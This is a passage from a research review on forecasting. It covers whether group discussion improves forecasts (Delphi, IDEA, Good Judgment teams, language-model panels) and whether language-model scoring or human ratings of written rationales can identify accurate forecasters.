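Discussion moved the median more often than the numbers had, but about as often in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Groups using Delphi were more accurate on 13 indices than groups free to choose their own methods, and less accurate on two. Afterwards each group met to discuss four or five of the indices. The two Delphi groups' answers got worse on seven of the nine they discussed, while the other two groups' answers improved on six of nine. Discussion may help groups that start badly and harm those that start well. With so few indices, the pattern could also arise because better forecasts have less room to improve.

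Later research did not contradict these findings. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two, but it found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. The problem may therefore be how ordinary groups discuss a question, and discussion could still help in a procedure with better rules.

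#### IDEA in the geopolitical tournament

One team in the geopolitical tournament used the IDEA protocol, in which people make their second estimates privately. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten answered some or all of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues compared each person's average Brier score before and after discussion. Most people who changed their forecasts moved towards what happened. They also became more confident, giving narrower ranges around their best estimates.

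Nobody in this study answered twice without a discussion in between, so Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the second attempt alone might explain the gain. That possibility deserves serious consideration because people in the 1996 experiment improved without any feedback.

The team's website recorded what people did during the discussion. Among those who answered at least 20 questions, people who wrote more comments, shared more sources and opened more of other people's sources had clearly better Brier scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as support for discussion, but the evidence is weak because keenness could explain both the activity and the accuracy. The same is true of the forecasters who wrote rationales. A stronger test would be to check whether active people improved more between their first and second answers.

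How active people were in the discussion had no clear relation to how wide their ranges were. Hanea and colleagues therefore speculate that people became more confident because they had seen the other members' ranges, not because of the discussion. If so, reading the arguments might improve a forecast, while seeing the other members' ranges makes people more confident in it whether or not it has improved.

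Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, compared IDEA with other ways of producing a group forecast. IDEA did well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Some of the results were not statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect important effects. The researchers credit the discussion with removing ambiguities in the questions as well as spreading knowledge.

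#### What discussion costs

Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel, and discussion can make those errors more alike. If each person's error has a variance of 1 and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n people's forecasts has an error variance of

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ten people and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the variance of the group's average error is 0.37 times that of one person's error. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.4, the ratio would be 0.46. The variance of each person's error would then have to fall by about a fifth for the group to be as accurate as before.

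*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that the groups in the tournament data lost relatively little independence and that gains in accuracy made up for the loss. The private second estimates may have helped.

#### IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on quantities that conservation managers care about. The 14 questions were about the Great Barrier Reef in the coming months, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count at a particular reef. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and the researchers randomly divided them into eight groups. Each group saw its members' anonymous estimates and comments. For ten days, members sent further comments to a facilitator, who emailed them to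 the group daily. Fifty-eight people completed the second round, and the researchers later learned the answers to all but one of the questions.

People typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates. Of the 44 who changed at least one, 36 became more accurate overall and 8 became less accurate. For the typical person, about two thirds of the changes were improvements. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate.

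Most of the groups' advantage over a typical individual came from averaging. On the study's measure of error, the median first-round score was 0.042 for individuals and 0.031 for the groups' averages. Discussion reduced the groups' median score further, to 0.027. The groups' ranges should have contained the true answer 80 percent of the time. They contained it 69 percent of the time before discussion and 77 percent after.

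Some of the largest improvements came from correcting mistakes. One participant estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then apologised for the error during the discussion and lowered the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion may have prompted the correction, but seeing 60 next to the other estimates might have been enough. Correcting such errors is still useful, particularly for a small panel that takes the mean, because a single one can badly distort the average.

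Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group either, and say the gains may have come from feedback and discussion or just from asking people to revise. They saw little sign that people had moved toward the group's view, since most kept their first estimates. People may even have revised too little, because their revisions were often improvements.

### Working in teams

The Good Judgment Project had some of its forecasters work in teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that team members shared information and discussed the reasons for their beliefs. Working in teams improved their calibration and their resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Probability training also improved both.

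This is better evidence than a comparison of first and last answers, because the project compared teams with forecasters who worked alone. However, it measures the combined effect of everything involved in being on a team. Team members could read one another's reasons, but they could also see news articles they would otherwise have missed and correct one another's misreadings of a question. They may also have put in more effort because others were relying on them. The results do not show how much each of these contributed.

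The project also placed the most accurate 2 percent of its first-year forecasters, called superforecasters, in elite teams, and their accuracy improved further. The influence of teammates' reasons is even harder to isolate here, because superforecasters were more skilled than other forecasters and also had unusually skilled teammates.

*What makes foreign policy teams tick (2019)* statistically analyzed team members' writing and found that more cooperative teams were more accurate. Cooperation may have helped them, for example by making members more willing to share what only they knew. Diligent forecasters may also be both more accurate and more helpful to their teammates. To find out, researchers would have to give some randomly chosen teams a reason to cooperate more, or let some teams exchange only links and others only arguments.

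### Panels of language models

Researchers can run a panel of language models hundreds of times at little cost, and can fill it with copies of a single member, which they can't do with people. The results provide little direct evidence about human experts, whose knowledge and motives differ, but such panels make the missing comparisons easier to run.

Schneider and Schramm gave 202 questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts with the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. Some groups combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others had three copies of one model. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

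| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, each with its own information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, each with its own information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The only significant improvement was about 4 percent, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the correct outcome from 60.6 to 61.8 percent. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having run four tests, and under the most common adjustment this result would narrowly miss significance.

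The copies also had a second attempt and read three sets of reasons, but they got slightly worse, if anything. A second attempt is therefore unlikely to explain the gain among different models. But the models always saw the forecasts and the reasons together, so the gain could have come from either. Li and colleagues' experiment separated the two and found no clear difference between their effects.

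In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models, again from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimate how many plastic discs were in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The models then held an online chat of up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer. In a separate numbers-only condition, each model saw the other two models' estimates without any conversation and revised its own.

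Seeing the group's numbers made the models' estimates more accurate, and conversation improved them more. The average of a group's three first answers was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the answer the group agreed on by a factor of about 2.5. The models' private estimates after the chat were slightly better still. Most experiments with people lack this comparison between conversation and numbers alone. The result rests on only 14 photographs, though, and the models' messages averaged seven words, so their ten rounds of chat may have been closer to bargaining over a number than to exchanging reasons.

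The same method worked on two harder tasks. The models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the groups' agreed ratings matched the conference's decisions better than the averages of their first ratings. The models also forecast the 2026 men's football World Cup, answering 12 questions about group winners and 32 about knockout matches. For each question, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the average of the agreed forecasts from four groups of models with the average of twelve independent forecasts. The agreed forecasts were more accurate on 31 of the 44 questions. They were statistically indistinguishable from the prices on a real-money prediction market, even though the models had no information about the previous year's results or injuries. Forty-four questions are too few to rule out a modest difference from the market. This part of the study had no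 numbers-only condition.

Conversation did not help copies of a single model with either the photographs or the papers, which agrees with Schneider and Schramm's result. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that conversation helps only when the participants differ.

They also found that Google's model working alone was more accurate than the groups' agreed answers on the photographs and the football, as was Anthropic's on the papers. This suggests that different models may have gained because a group could beat its own average just by moving towards its strongest member's answers, even if the conversation produced no new insight. That would still be useful, because nobody knew beforehand which model would be strongest on each task. Researchers could test whether reasons helped the groups recognise the strongest member by having the models exchange only numbers and levels of confidence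 for the same ten rounds.

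## Can the text of a rationale show which forecasts to trust?

The manager at the shipping company has to choose between forecasts before anyone knows whether the dockers will strike, and may know nothing about the five experts' past accuracy. If good forecasters explain themselves differently from bad ones, their writing could help the manager choose. Researchers have found such differences, but so far they are more useful for spotting weak forecasts than for picking the best.

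### Early attempts with word lists

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with written justifications from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They trained software to separate the 500 most accurate forecasters from the 500 least accurate using only their writing. It was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The better forecasters made more uncertain statements, wrote more about the past and quoted outside sources more often.

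In a second dataset, of company earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts, Zong and colleagues compared good and bad forecasts by the same person. This time the notes behind the more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. The researchers' explanation is that skilled people express more doubt in general, but anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. If so, a word like "perhaps" gives the manager a slight reason to favour one expert over another, but also a slight reason to trust that forecast less than the same expert's more confident ones. The evidence is thin, since the two results come from different fields and one rests on 19 people.

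Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues tested two ideas from the psychology of judgement, that accurate forecasters use more comparison classes and that they show more "dialectical complexity", which means weighing conflicting views (more "howevers") instead of piling up points on one side (more "moreovers"). The results supported both. In a 2019 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had a correlation of .18 with comparison classes, .20 with dialectical complexity and .12 with the length of the rationale. In the geopolitical tournament of 2011 to 2015, the correlations were .32 for comparison classes and .28 for dialectical complexity.

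In that tournament's last season, forecasters' use of comparison classes correlated more strongly with accuracy when software measured it from their written rationales (.33) than when they reported it themselves by ticking a box (.15).

### Sixty markers and a language model

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues had to train their software on examples of a single idea, comparison classes, which it recognised from words such as "average", "last" and "year". A large language model can work from a one-sentence description of an idea, so researchers can test many ideas at once. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues wrote sixty such descriptions, which they call Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), and predicted beforehand whether each would be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

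The researchers started with 424,764 rationales from the geopolitical tournament. Many gave no reasons, and the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times. The 55,463 they analysed were people's first rationales on yes-or-no questions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each rationale along with the forecast, the question and the rules for settling it. GPT-4oScored every pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for some evidence or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

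#### Measuring accuracy

A Brier score alone would reward people for choosing easy questions, so the researchers compared each forecast's score with that of the median of the previous eleven forecasts. Suppose that median gives a 20 percent chance of a strike, and the next forecaster says 10 percent. If there is no strike, the median scores 0.04 and the forecaster 0.01, a lead of 0.03 for the forecaster. If there is a strike, the median scores 0.64 and the forecaster 0.81, a deficit of 0.17.

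A forecaster's accuracy over a season was the average of their standardised Brier scores across the questions. Including only people who had written usable rationales on at least ten questions gave 1,770 season records.

#### Turning sixty scores into one

The researchers next needed a weight for each pattern. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors, but with dozens of patterns it will also fit accidents in the data. They used a variant called LASSO, which minimises

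Σ (y − b₀ − Σ bⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σ |bⱼ|

where y is accuracy, xⱼ is the score on pattern j, bⱼ is that pattern's weight and b₀ is a constant. The last term is a penalty on the total size of the weights. If the patterns were unrelated to one another, the penalty would move every ordinary weight towards zero by the same amount, and set a weight to zero if it was smaller than that amount. With a reduction of 0.003, for example, a weight of 0.012 would become 0.009 and a weight of 0.002 would disappear. A larger λ removes more patterns. The researchers chose λ by checking which value predicted best on data they had set aside.

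They divided the questions into five sets so that they would not test the weights on the forecasts used to fit them. They fitted the weights on four sets, used them to predict accuracy in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted accuracy in all five. The predicted accuracy is the composite score. They divided the season records in the same way to predict forecasters' accuracy.

The researchers dropped 10 of the 60 patterns because they were so rare. Of the remaining 50, 19 received a weight in the composite for single forecasts and 20 in the composite for forecasters. The table shows some of these patterns.

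| Pattern | What the language model looks for | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The number fits the text | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | The outcome is described as certain or out of the question | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Timing | The time left before the deadline affects the forecast | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Statistical Reasoning | Past cases, base rates or other data | 0.001 | 0.001 |
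| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for only one outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Extreme Confidence | The event "will" or "will not" happen | −0.019 | 0 |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation made too simple | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Inside View | Only the case at hand, with no precedents | 0 | −0.027 |

A pattern can have a tiny weight and still be related to accuracy. Statistical reasoning includes the use of comparison classes, which did well in the earlier work. But the Inside View pattern is almost the opposite of statistical reasoning, so once the forecaster composite includes one of them, the other probably adds little.

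The signs of the weights are also harder to interpret than the names suggest. Calling an outcome impossible raises the composite, but saying flatly that it will not happen lowers it, so a forecaster who used the table as a writing guide would get contradictory advice.

### How well the markers predict accuracy

The composite correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. When the researchers applied the same procedure to 122 features from older text tools, such as emotional tone, pronouns and the comparison-class score, the correlations were .06 and .39. The markers' advantage was statistically significant in both cases. Among the individual patterns with a clear relation to accuracy, 21 of 23 went in the predicted direction for single forecasts and 34 of 36 for forecasters.

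A correlation of .19 means that the composite accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in single forecasts' results, compared with about 26 percent of the variation in forecasters' results.

#### Why the figure rises with averaging

Most of the difference comes from luck in single outcomes. If the forecaster who said 10 percent in the strike example was exactly right about the probability, their expected lead over the crowd is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Over 36 independent questions like this one, the standard deviation of the average lead would fall to 0.01, the same as the expected lead. So even a perfect measure of reasoning would correlate weakly with the result of one question.

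Averaging also gives a better measure of the writing, because thirty notes of 35 words are a much larger sample of how somebody thinks than one.

The two correlations measure slightly different things. The season measure covers each question until it closes, so it rewards people who keep revising their forecasts, while the measure for single forecasts covers only the first attempt. Some of the .51 may come from signs of diligence in the text, and the figure suggests more confidence than a reader should have when judging a single rationale.

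#### Why the worst forecasts stand out

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their composite scores. From the lowest group to the third lowest, average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 to −0.04. It rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Among groups of forecasters, accuracy again rose most across the lowest three, from −0.19 to 0.05, but it also rose by 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three.

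The scoring probably explains part of this pattern. If the crowd says 10 percent and the event does not happen, a forecaster can score at most 0.01 better than the crowd but up to 0.99 worse. Terrible forecasts therefore score much further from the average than excellent ones, which makes them easier for any marker to detect.

Written reasons also reveal some mistakes directly, such as when someone writes that a strike is very unlikely but enters a probability of 80 percent. But a rationale with no visible flaw may still rest on a false report or omit the most important fact. GPT-4o scored only the text and could not check its claims, so an invented sentence about the union halls would get the same score as a true one.

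The markers show which kinds of reasoning appear in a rationale but give little information about whether the argument is coherent. Górska, Lawrence and Reed (2024), in *FORECAST2023*, mapped the claims and inferences in 120 forecasts so that researchers could study the structure of the arguments. They left the question of whether structure predicts accuracy to later work.

### Is the signal really in the reasoning?

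GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the rationale, and the pattern with the largest positive weight is a comparison of the two. Some of the composite's success may therefore come from the forecast itself. If most of the dramatic events in the tournament's questions never happened, people who gave low probabilities and called the event impossible would have done well whatever their reasons. The researchers tried six variations of the prompt, but all of them included the forecast. Scoring the same rationales without it would be a simple way to measure how much the prose contributes.

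Outcomes in a language model's training data might also influence its judgments. The tournament ended in 2015, and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023. If that data showed that a president had stayed in office, the model might find confirmation bias in every rationale that predicted the president's fall.

To test for this, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues applied the composite, with its weights from the old tournament, to a forecasting experiment whose questions resolved in summer 2025. Participants in that experiment had given percentiles for quantities rather than probabilities of events, so the researchers reworded five of the patterns and ranked the forecasts on each question by how well their percentiles fitted the true value.

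| Accuracy of | Older text tools, 2011–2015 | EQM composite, 2011–2015 | EQM composite, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | .06 | .19 | .16 |
| Forecasters | .39 | .51 | .46 |

The correlations barely fell even though the questions, the forecasters and the answer format had all changed, so GPT-4o's memory of the outcomes cannot explain most of the signal. The test included 42,809 rationales but covered only 24 questions. If most of those questions happened to favor cautious forecasters, cautious writing would have looked like a sign of skill. Testing more sets of questions would show how much the result depends on these 24.

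The scores were also reasonably stable when the researchers changed the method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correlations of .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters. Shuffling the order of the patterns left about nine in ten of GPT-4o's scores unchanged.

Many of GPT-4o's scores changed when it scored each pattern separately instead of scoring all sixty together. Scoring separately, it found clear evidence in 497 of 500 sampled rationales that the text and the forecast did not match, whereas scoring together, it found a match in nearly every rationale. An organisation that used only its five favourite patterns therefore could not assume that the published results would apply.

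### Text compared with a track record

An organisation that already knows its forecasters has evidence besides the text of their rationales. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared the markers in the text with that evidence by using one season of the tournament to predict the next.

| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
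| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Making smaller revisions | .13 | .57 |
| EQM composite | .16 | .55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Older text tools | .05 | .43 |
| Length of rationales | .03 | .30 |

The text of a rationale was a slightly better guide to the quality of a single forecast than the forecaster's past accuracy. The text contains information about that particular forecast, while a track record is the same for everything a person writes. Past accuracy was clearly the best indicator for choosing forecasters.

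The figures for forecasters probably overstate how well several of the indicators predict accuracy. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered, so the measure partly reflects participation. They also included the number of questions answered in the composite for forecasters, so its .55 does not come from the text alone.

The .70 correlation with future accuracy is for past accuracy alone. The study does not report how much the text would add, which depends on how strongly past accuracy and the composite correlate with each other. If they correlated at .5, using both would raise the correlation with future accuracy to .74, but at .7 the gain would be negligible. An organisation with several seasons of scored forecasts may therefore learn little more about its forecasters' accuracy from their rationales.

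Text is most useful when a forecaster has no track record, because even one rationale can be scored the day it arrives. Zong and colleagues tried something similar with each forecaster's earliest justification. Of the 100 people their best model ranked highest, 67 were in the more accurate half. Ranking people by the Brier score of the same forecast identified 62, and required waiting for the outcome. Zong and colleagues warn that they had not checked how their models treat different demographic groups, and that nobody should use the models for decisions that might affect careers.

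### Using the text to improve an aggregate

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tested whether dropping the forecasts with the worst composite scores improves the group's answer. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the twenty or the ten with the best scores, and compared their aggregate with that of all thirty. Selecting forecasts by the quality of their own rationales barely improved the median.

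The composite is good at finding terrible forecasts, but removing them often barely changes the median, because outliers have little influence on it. On the port panel, the median is 10 percent with or without the expert who said 60. Among the remaining forecasts, the composite can hardly tell the good from the average.

Selecting people worked better, with the clearest gains coming from ranking forecasters by their accuracy in the previous season or by the average composite score of their rationales. A person's average is a steadier measure of skill than a single rationale, and it can distinguish good forecasters from middling ones. Keeping the better forecasters can therefore shift the median of the group's answers.

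The researchers selected forecasts by the average quality of each person's rationales over the whole season, including rationales written after the forecast in question. In practice, an organiser would not have those later rationales when choosing forecasts. Early in a season, an organiser would have only a few rationales from each person and could expect a smaller gain.

#### Weighting people by their reasons

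Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, kept every forecast but gave some more weight than others. They wanted to set the weights without the seed questions that Cooke's method needs, so they looked for behaviour that might be associated with accuracy. Some of the 21 formulas they compared gave more weight to people who offered more distinct reasons, and others to people who wrote longer comments, gave narrower ranges or changed their minds more after discussion.

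The reason-based weights could be tested on only one dataset, in which people judged whether 25 research findings would hold up in a repeat study. People who gave more distinct reasons were more accurate, but the averages weighted by reasons had some of the worse Brier scores among the 21 formulas compared.

This is weak evidence against using reasons. All the formulas scored between 0.11 and 0.15, and with 25 findings such differences could easily be due to chance. The participants had also met in person, and Hanea and colleagues doubt that everyone typed in what they had already said aloud. The formula that did best overall moved the average further from 50 percent, but it had an advantage because the researchers had tuned one of its settings on the same data.

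Counting reasons is also a crude way of judging them. On the port panel, the expert who knows about the union halls gives only one reason. Suppose each expert's weight is proportional to the number of reasons given, and the expert who cites the negotiations and forecasts 10 percent lists four while everyone else gives one. The group's probability falls from 21 to 17 percent, even if none of the extra reasons is as informative as the sentence about the halls.

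### Rationales written by AI forecasters

The markers came from research on people, many of whom wrote a hurried line or two. AI forecasters search the web and always write fluent explanations, so their rationales may rarely show the signs of a careless person.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared several AI forecasters on questions from the last months of 2025. They let the forecasters search only a stored collection of web pages, to stop them from looking up the answers. The researchers' own system, which used methods such as averaging several runs and correcting known biases, was the most accurate.

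Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each rationale, including its own, and ranked ten items by how prominent they were. The items came from the checklist that the Good Judgment Project used to train its forecasters. The table gives the percentage of rationales in which an item ranked in the top three, together with each system's Brier score.

| | Liptay and colleagues' system | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
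|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the forecast might prove wrong | 38% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Other perspectives | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Comparison classes | 39% | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Hunting for information | 38% | 94% | 84% | 97% |
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The most accurate system gave far more space to the ways it could be wrong and to other points of view. This resembles the earlier finding that accurate human forecasters weigh conflicting views. The systems differed much less clearly in their use of comparison classes.

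The resemblance may be partly an effect of layout. Liptay and colleagues had designed a structure for their own system's rationales, while the other systems' rationales had no prescribed structure. A rationale with a section on what could go wrong will score well on that item whether or not the section affected the forecast. The items were also ranked, so one could rise only if another fell. The human experts who reviewed the results thought that comparisons on two items, including the search for information, were unrealistic, and left those items out of the main comparison.

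With only four systems, the study also cannot show whether the markers distinguish any one system's better forecasts from its worse ones. A manager who uses a single AI forecaster needs to know which of its forecasts to doubt. To test this, researchers would have to score many rationales from the same system and compare the scores with the outcomes, as Karvetski, Huang and colleagues did with people.

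Liptay and colleagues had expert human forecasters examine 130 of the Claude system's worst results, chosen for their poor scores or because the researchers' own system had done much better. The experts judged most of the forecasts to be high quality and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many of the others may have been sensible forecasts where the unlikely outcome happened, and a careful reader of their rationales would have had little reason to distrust them.

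One of the 24 errors was on the question of whether a Nigerian union of university staff would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The Claude system gave a probability of 72 percent. Its rationale cited the two-week warning strike the union had already begun, the indefinite strike it had announced as the next step, and the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". But at the same press conference the president had said that the union would meet later to decide. Liptay and colleagues' system found signs of progress in the negotiations and gave 30 percent. The union suspended its action after nine days and signed an agreement with the government in December.

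The Claude system's rationale included concrete facts, a named source and a clear timetable, so it would probably score well on a checklist. But it presented a bargaining threat as a commitment, and a reader would need to know something about unions to notice the mistake.

### Would forecasters game the markers?

The people who wrote the tournament's rationales did not know that a language model would score them. If an organisation announced that it would select forecasters by their EQM scores, forecasters would have a reason to write rationales that score well. Scoring a rationale costs about a cent, so a forecaster could have software rewrite the text until the score was high enough, without reconsidering the forecast.

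Coaching does harm when it changes some scores more than others for reasons unrelated to skill. If it raised every score equally, the ranking would stay the same. If uncoached scores have variance V and coaching adds unrelated variation with variance G, the correlation with accuracy is multiplied by √(V / (V + G)). When G equals V, the correlation falls from .51 to .36 for forecasters and from .19 to .13 for single forecasts. The loss would be greater if the weakest forecasters, whom the composite is best at detecting, have the most to gain from coaching and work hardest to raise their scores.

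The tournament offers some indirect evidence that people can learn to write like better forecasters without becoming measurably more accurate. The organisers had randomly assigned some newcomers to a course in probability, and Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 of them with 199 who had no training. The trained group scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and the use of facts, and wrote an average of 43 words, compared with 29 for the untrained group. The two groups were almost equally accurate. Training did improve accuracy in the tournament as a whole, so this smaller sample may have missed a benefit.

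These increases would barely have changed the composite, because only one of the five patterns that rose, statistical reasoning, has any weight in it, and that weight is 0.001. The patterns with more weight look easier to fake, though. In under a minute, a forecaster could mention the deadline, delete a "will not" and adjust the wording to suit the number.

The accountability experiment comes closer to testing a known rubric, because the forecasters judged on process knew which guidelines to follow. In an analysis of all four seasons, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that judging forecasters on process added about 21 words to a rationale and slightly raised its comparison-class score, even after allowing for length. The associated gain in accuracy was only 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the gain associated with training. Within the experiment, forecasters judged on process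 were less accurate than those judged on accuracy. This result is not proof of gaming, since they may have been following the rules sincerely. But rewarding the signs of good reasoning improved accuracy much less than those signs had suggested.

Advice on good forecasting practice had mixed results with AI forecasters. Liptay and colleagues replaced a short prompt with a long one that included forecasting tips. The Claude system, which did its own research, scored 0.131 with either prompt. Gemini, which was given prepared research, improved from 0.141 to 0.129 with the long prompt. The tips may therefore change how a model reasons in some settings and only how it writes in others.

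Nobody in these studies stood to gain from a high EQM score, so the size of the problem remains unknown. An organisation that asks many short-term questions could detect it by checking each season whether the composite still predicts accuracy, and could refit the weights if it does not. Forecasts about the distant future have no outcomes to check against, so the organisation could not tell whether the composite had stopped working for them.

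## Do readers follow accurate reasons or merely persuasive ones?

Most people who receive a forecast with a rationale judge the forecast by reading the rationale. The manager at the shipping company would read the five experts' sentences and decide whom to believe, probably without scoring anything. This works only if the reasons that convince the manager tend to come with the better forecasts.

### What raters rewarded in the tournament

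In the geopolitical tournament, forecasters' ratings of one another's rationales correlated only .07 with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues based that figure on 58,104 ratings, about eleven per rationale, from people who had already forecast the same questions. Accuracy rose across the lowest third of the ratings and was flat after that, so an excellent rating did not indicate greater accuracy than a middling one.

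The raters mostly favored features associated with greater accuracy. They gave higher ratings to rationales with facts and concrete detail, and lower ones to rationales that relied on gut feeling or one-sided evidence. But they gave these features the wrong weights. Karvetski and colleagues fitted one regression to predict accuracy and another to predict the average rating, both using length and fifty reasoning patterns that a language model had scored. The two sets of weights had a correlation of just .06.

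| Feature of the rationale | Weight in predicting ratings | Weight in predicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length (square root of word count) | The largest of all, positive | Small, negative |
| Reliance on facts | Large, positive | Little |
| Extreme confidence | Close to zero | The largest of all, negative |

Facts may still be useful despite their small weight in predicting accuracy, because other patterns in the regression partly measure the same thing. Length was almost unrelated to accuracy even on its own, so it is harder to justify as a sign of accuracy.

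Suppose one expert writes two lines giving the strike rate at similar ports. Another writes a page about the union's history, leaders and finances, and ends by flatly predicting a strike. That flat prediction is the best reason to doubt the page, but raters with these habits would hardly mark it down and would prefer the page to the two lines.

Raters also disagreed with one another. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between ratings was .33. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged .24. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories, pairs agreed 68.6 percent of the time, but judging by the kappa of .12, they would have agreed about 64 percent of the time by chance.

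This disagreement cannot explain the .07 correlation with accuracy, because averaging eleven ratings removes most of it. If two raters' scores correlate at .33, the average of eleven raters should correlate with the average of another eleven at 11 × .33 / (1 + 10 × .33), or .84. The disagreement matters more to a manager who reads alone, because one person's rating would, by the same reasoning, correlate with accuracy at only about .04.

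On the same rationales, the automated score had a correlation of .23 with accuracy. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, because the language model's input included the forecast and the researchers had set the score's weights using outcomes from earlier seasons. The raters were also much better at judging writers than single forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged the ratings of each writer's rationales, the correlation with the writer's accuracy was .40, compared with .50 for the automated score. With only 141 writers, the difference between .40 and .50 could be due to chance.

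### A better result with a different question

Karvetski and colleagues checked the automated score using Team Dynamics, a 2025 forecasting experiment. Its participants also rated rationales, and their ratings of single forecasts were slightly better than the automated score.

| | Tournament, last season | Team Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| What raters judged | Usefulness, with reference to a training checklist | Helpfulness for updating their own forecast |
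| Questions | 87 yes-or-no questions | 24 questions about quantities |
| Ratings and accuracy of single forecasts | .07 | .19 |
| Automated score and accuracy of single forecasts | .23 | .16 |
| Ratings and accuracy of forecasters | .40 | .33 |
| Automated score and accuracy of forecasters | .50 | .46 |
| Ratings and length | .62 | .53 |

The wording of the rating question may account for part of the improvement. The top rating on the tournament's scale required "great integration" of a checklist the organisers taught, which included comparison classes, key players and unlikely events. A long rationale can cover more of it. A reader judging whether a rationale would help their own forecast may pay more attention to whether it contains anything new.

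The questions also differed. The true value of a quantity shows how far off each forecaster was, whereas a yes-or-no outcome is a crude test of a probability. But if less noisy scoring were the whole explanation, the automated score should have improved too, and it did slightly worse, though its weights came from the old tournament, which may have held it back. The raters were also different people, and with only 24 questions, a preference that happened to suit those questions could have looked like good judgement.

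Raters in Team Dynamics still favoured length, which had the highest correlation with ratings of any text feature measured, followed by facts. A rule fitted to predict ratings in the tournament also predicted the new ratings well, with a correlation of .54. So people's tastes barely changed between the two settings, but those tastes were not equally good guides to accuracy. Researchers could test whether the wording of the question matters by having the same people rate the same rationales under both instructions.

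### Hearing an answer with and without its explanation

Ratings measure what readers say they find useful, which may differ from what changes their minds. *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024) measured changes of mind directly, using 15 financial questions that each had an accepted right answer. One was whether actively managed investment funds earn more than passive ones after costs. The researchers paid one group to answer the questions and record a spoken explanation of each answer. These speakers were more likely to earn a bonus if their listeners answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead.

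Listeners first answered each question on their own. They then learned one speaker's answer, either alone or with the recorded explanation, and answered again. The answer alone raised the share of correct answers from 55.4 to 59.5 percent, and the answer with its explanation raised it from 55.2 to 62.7 percent. The extra gain from the explanation came entirely from listeners whose first answer was wrong.

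| Listener's first answer | Speaker's answer | Switched after the answer alone | Switched after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% |

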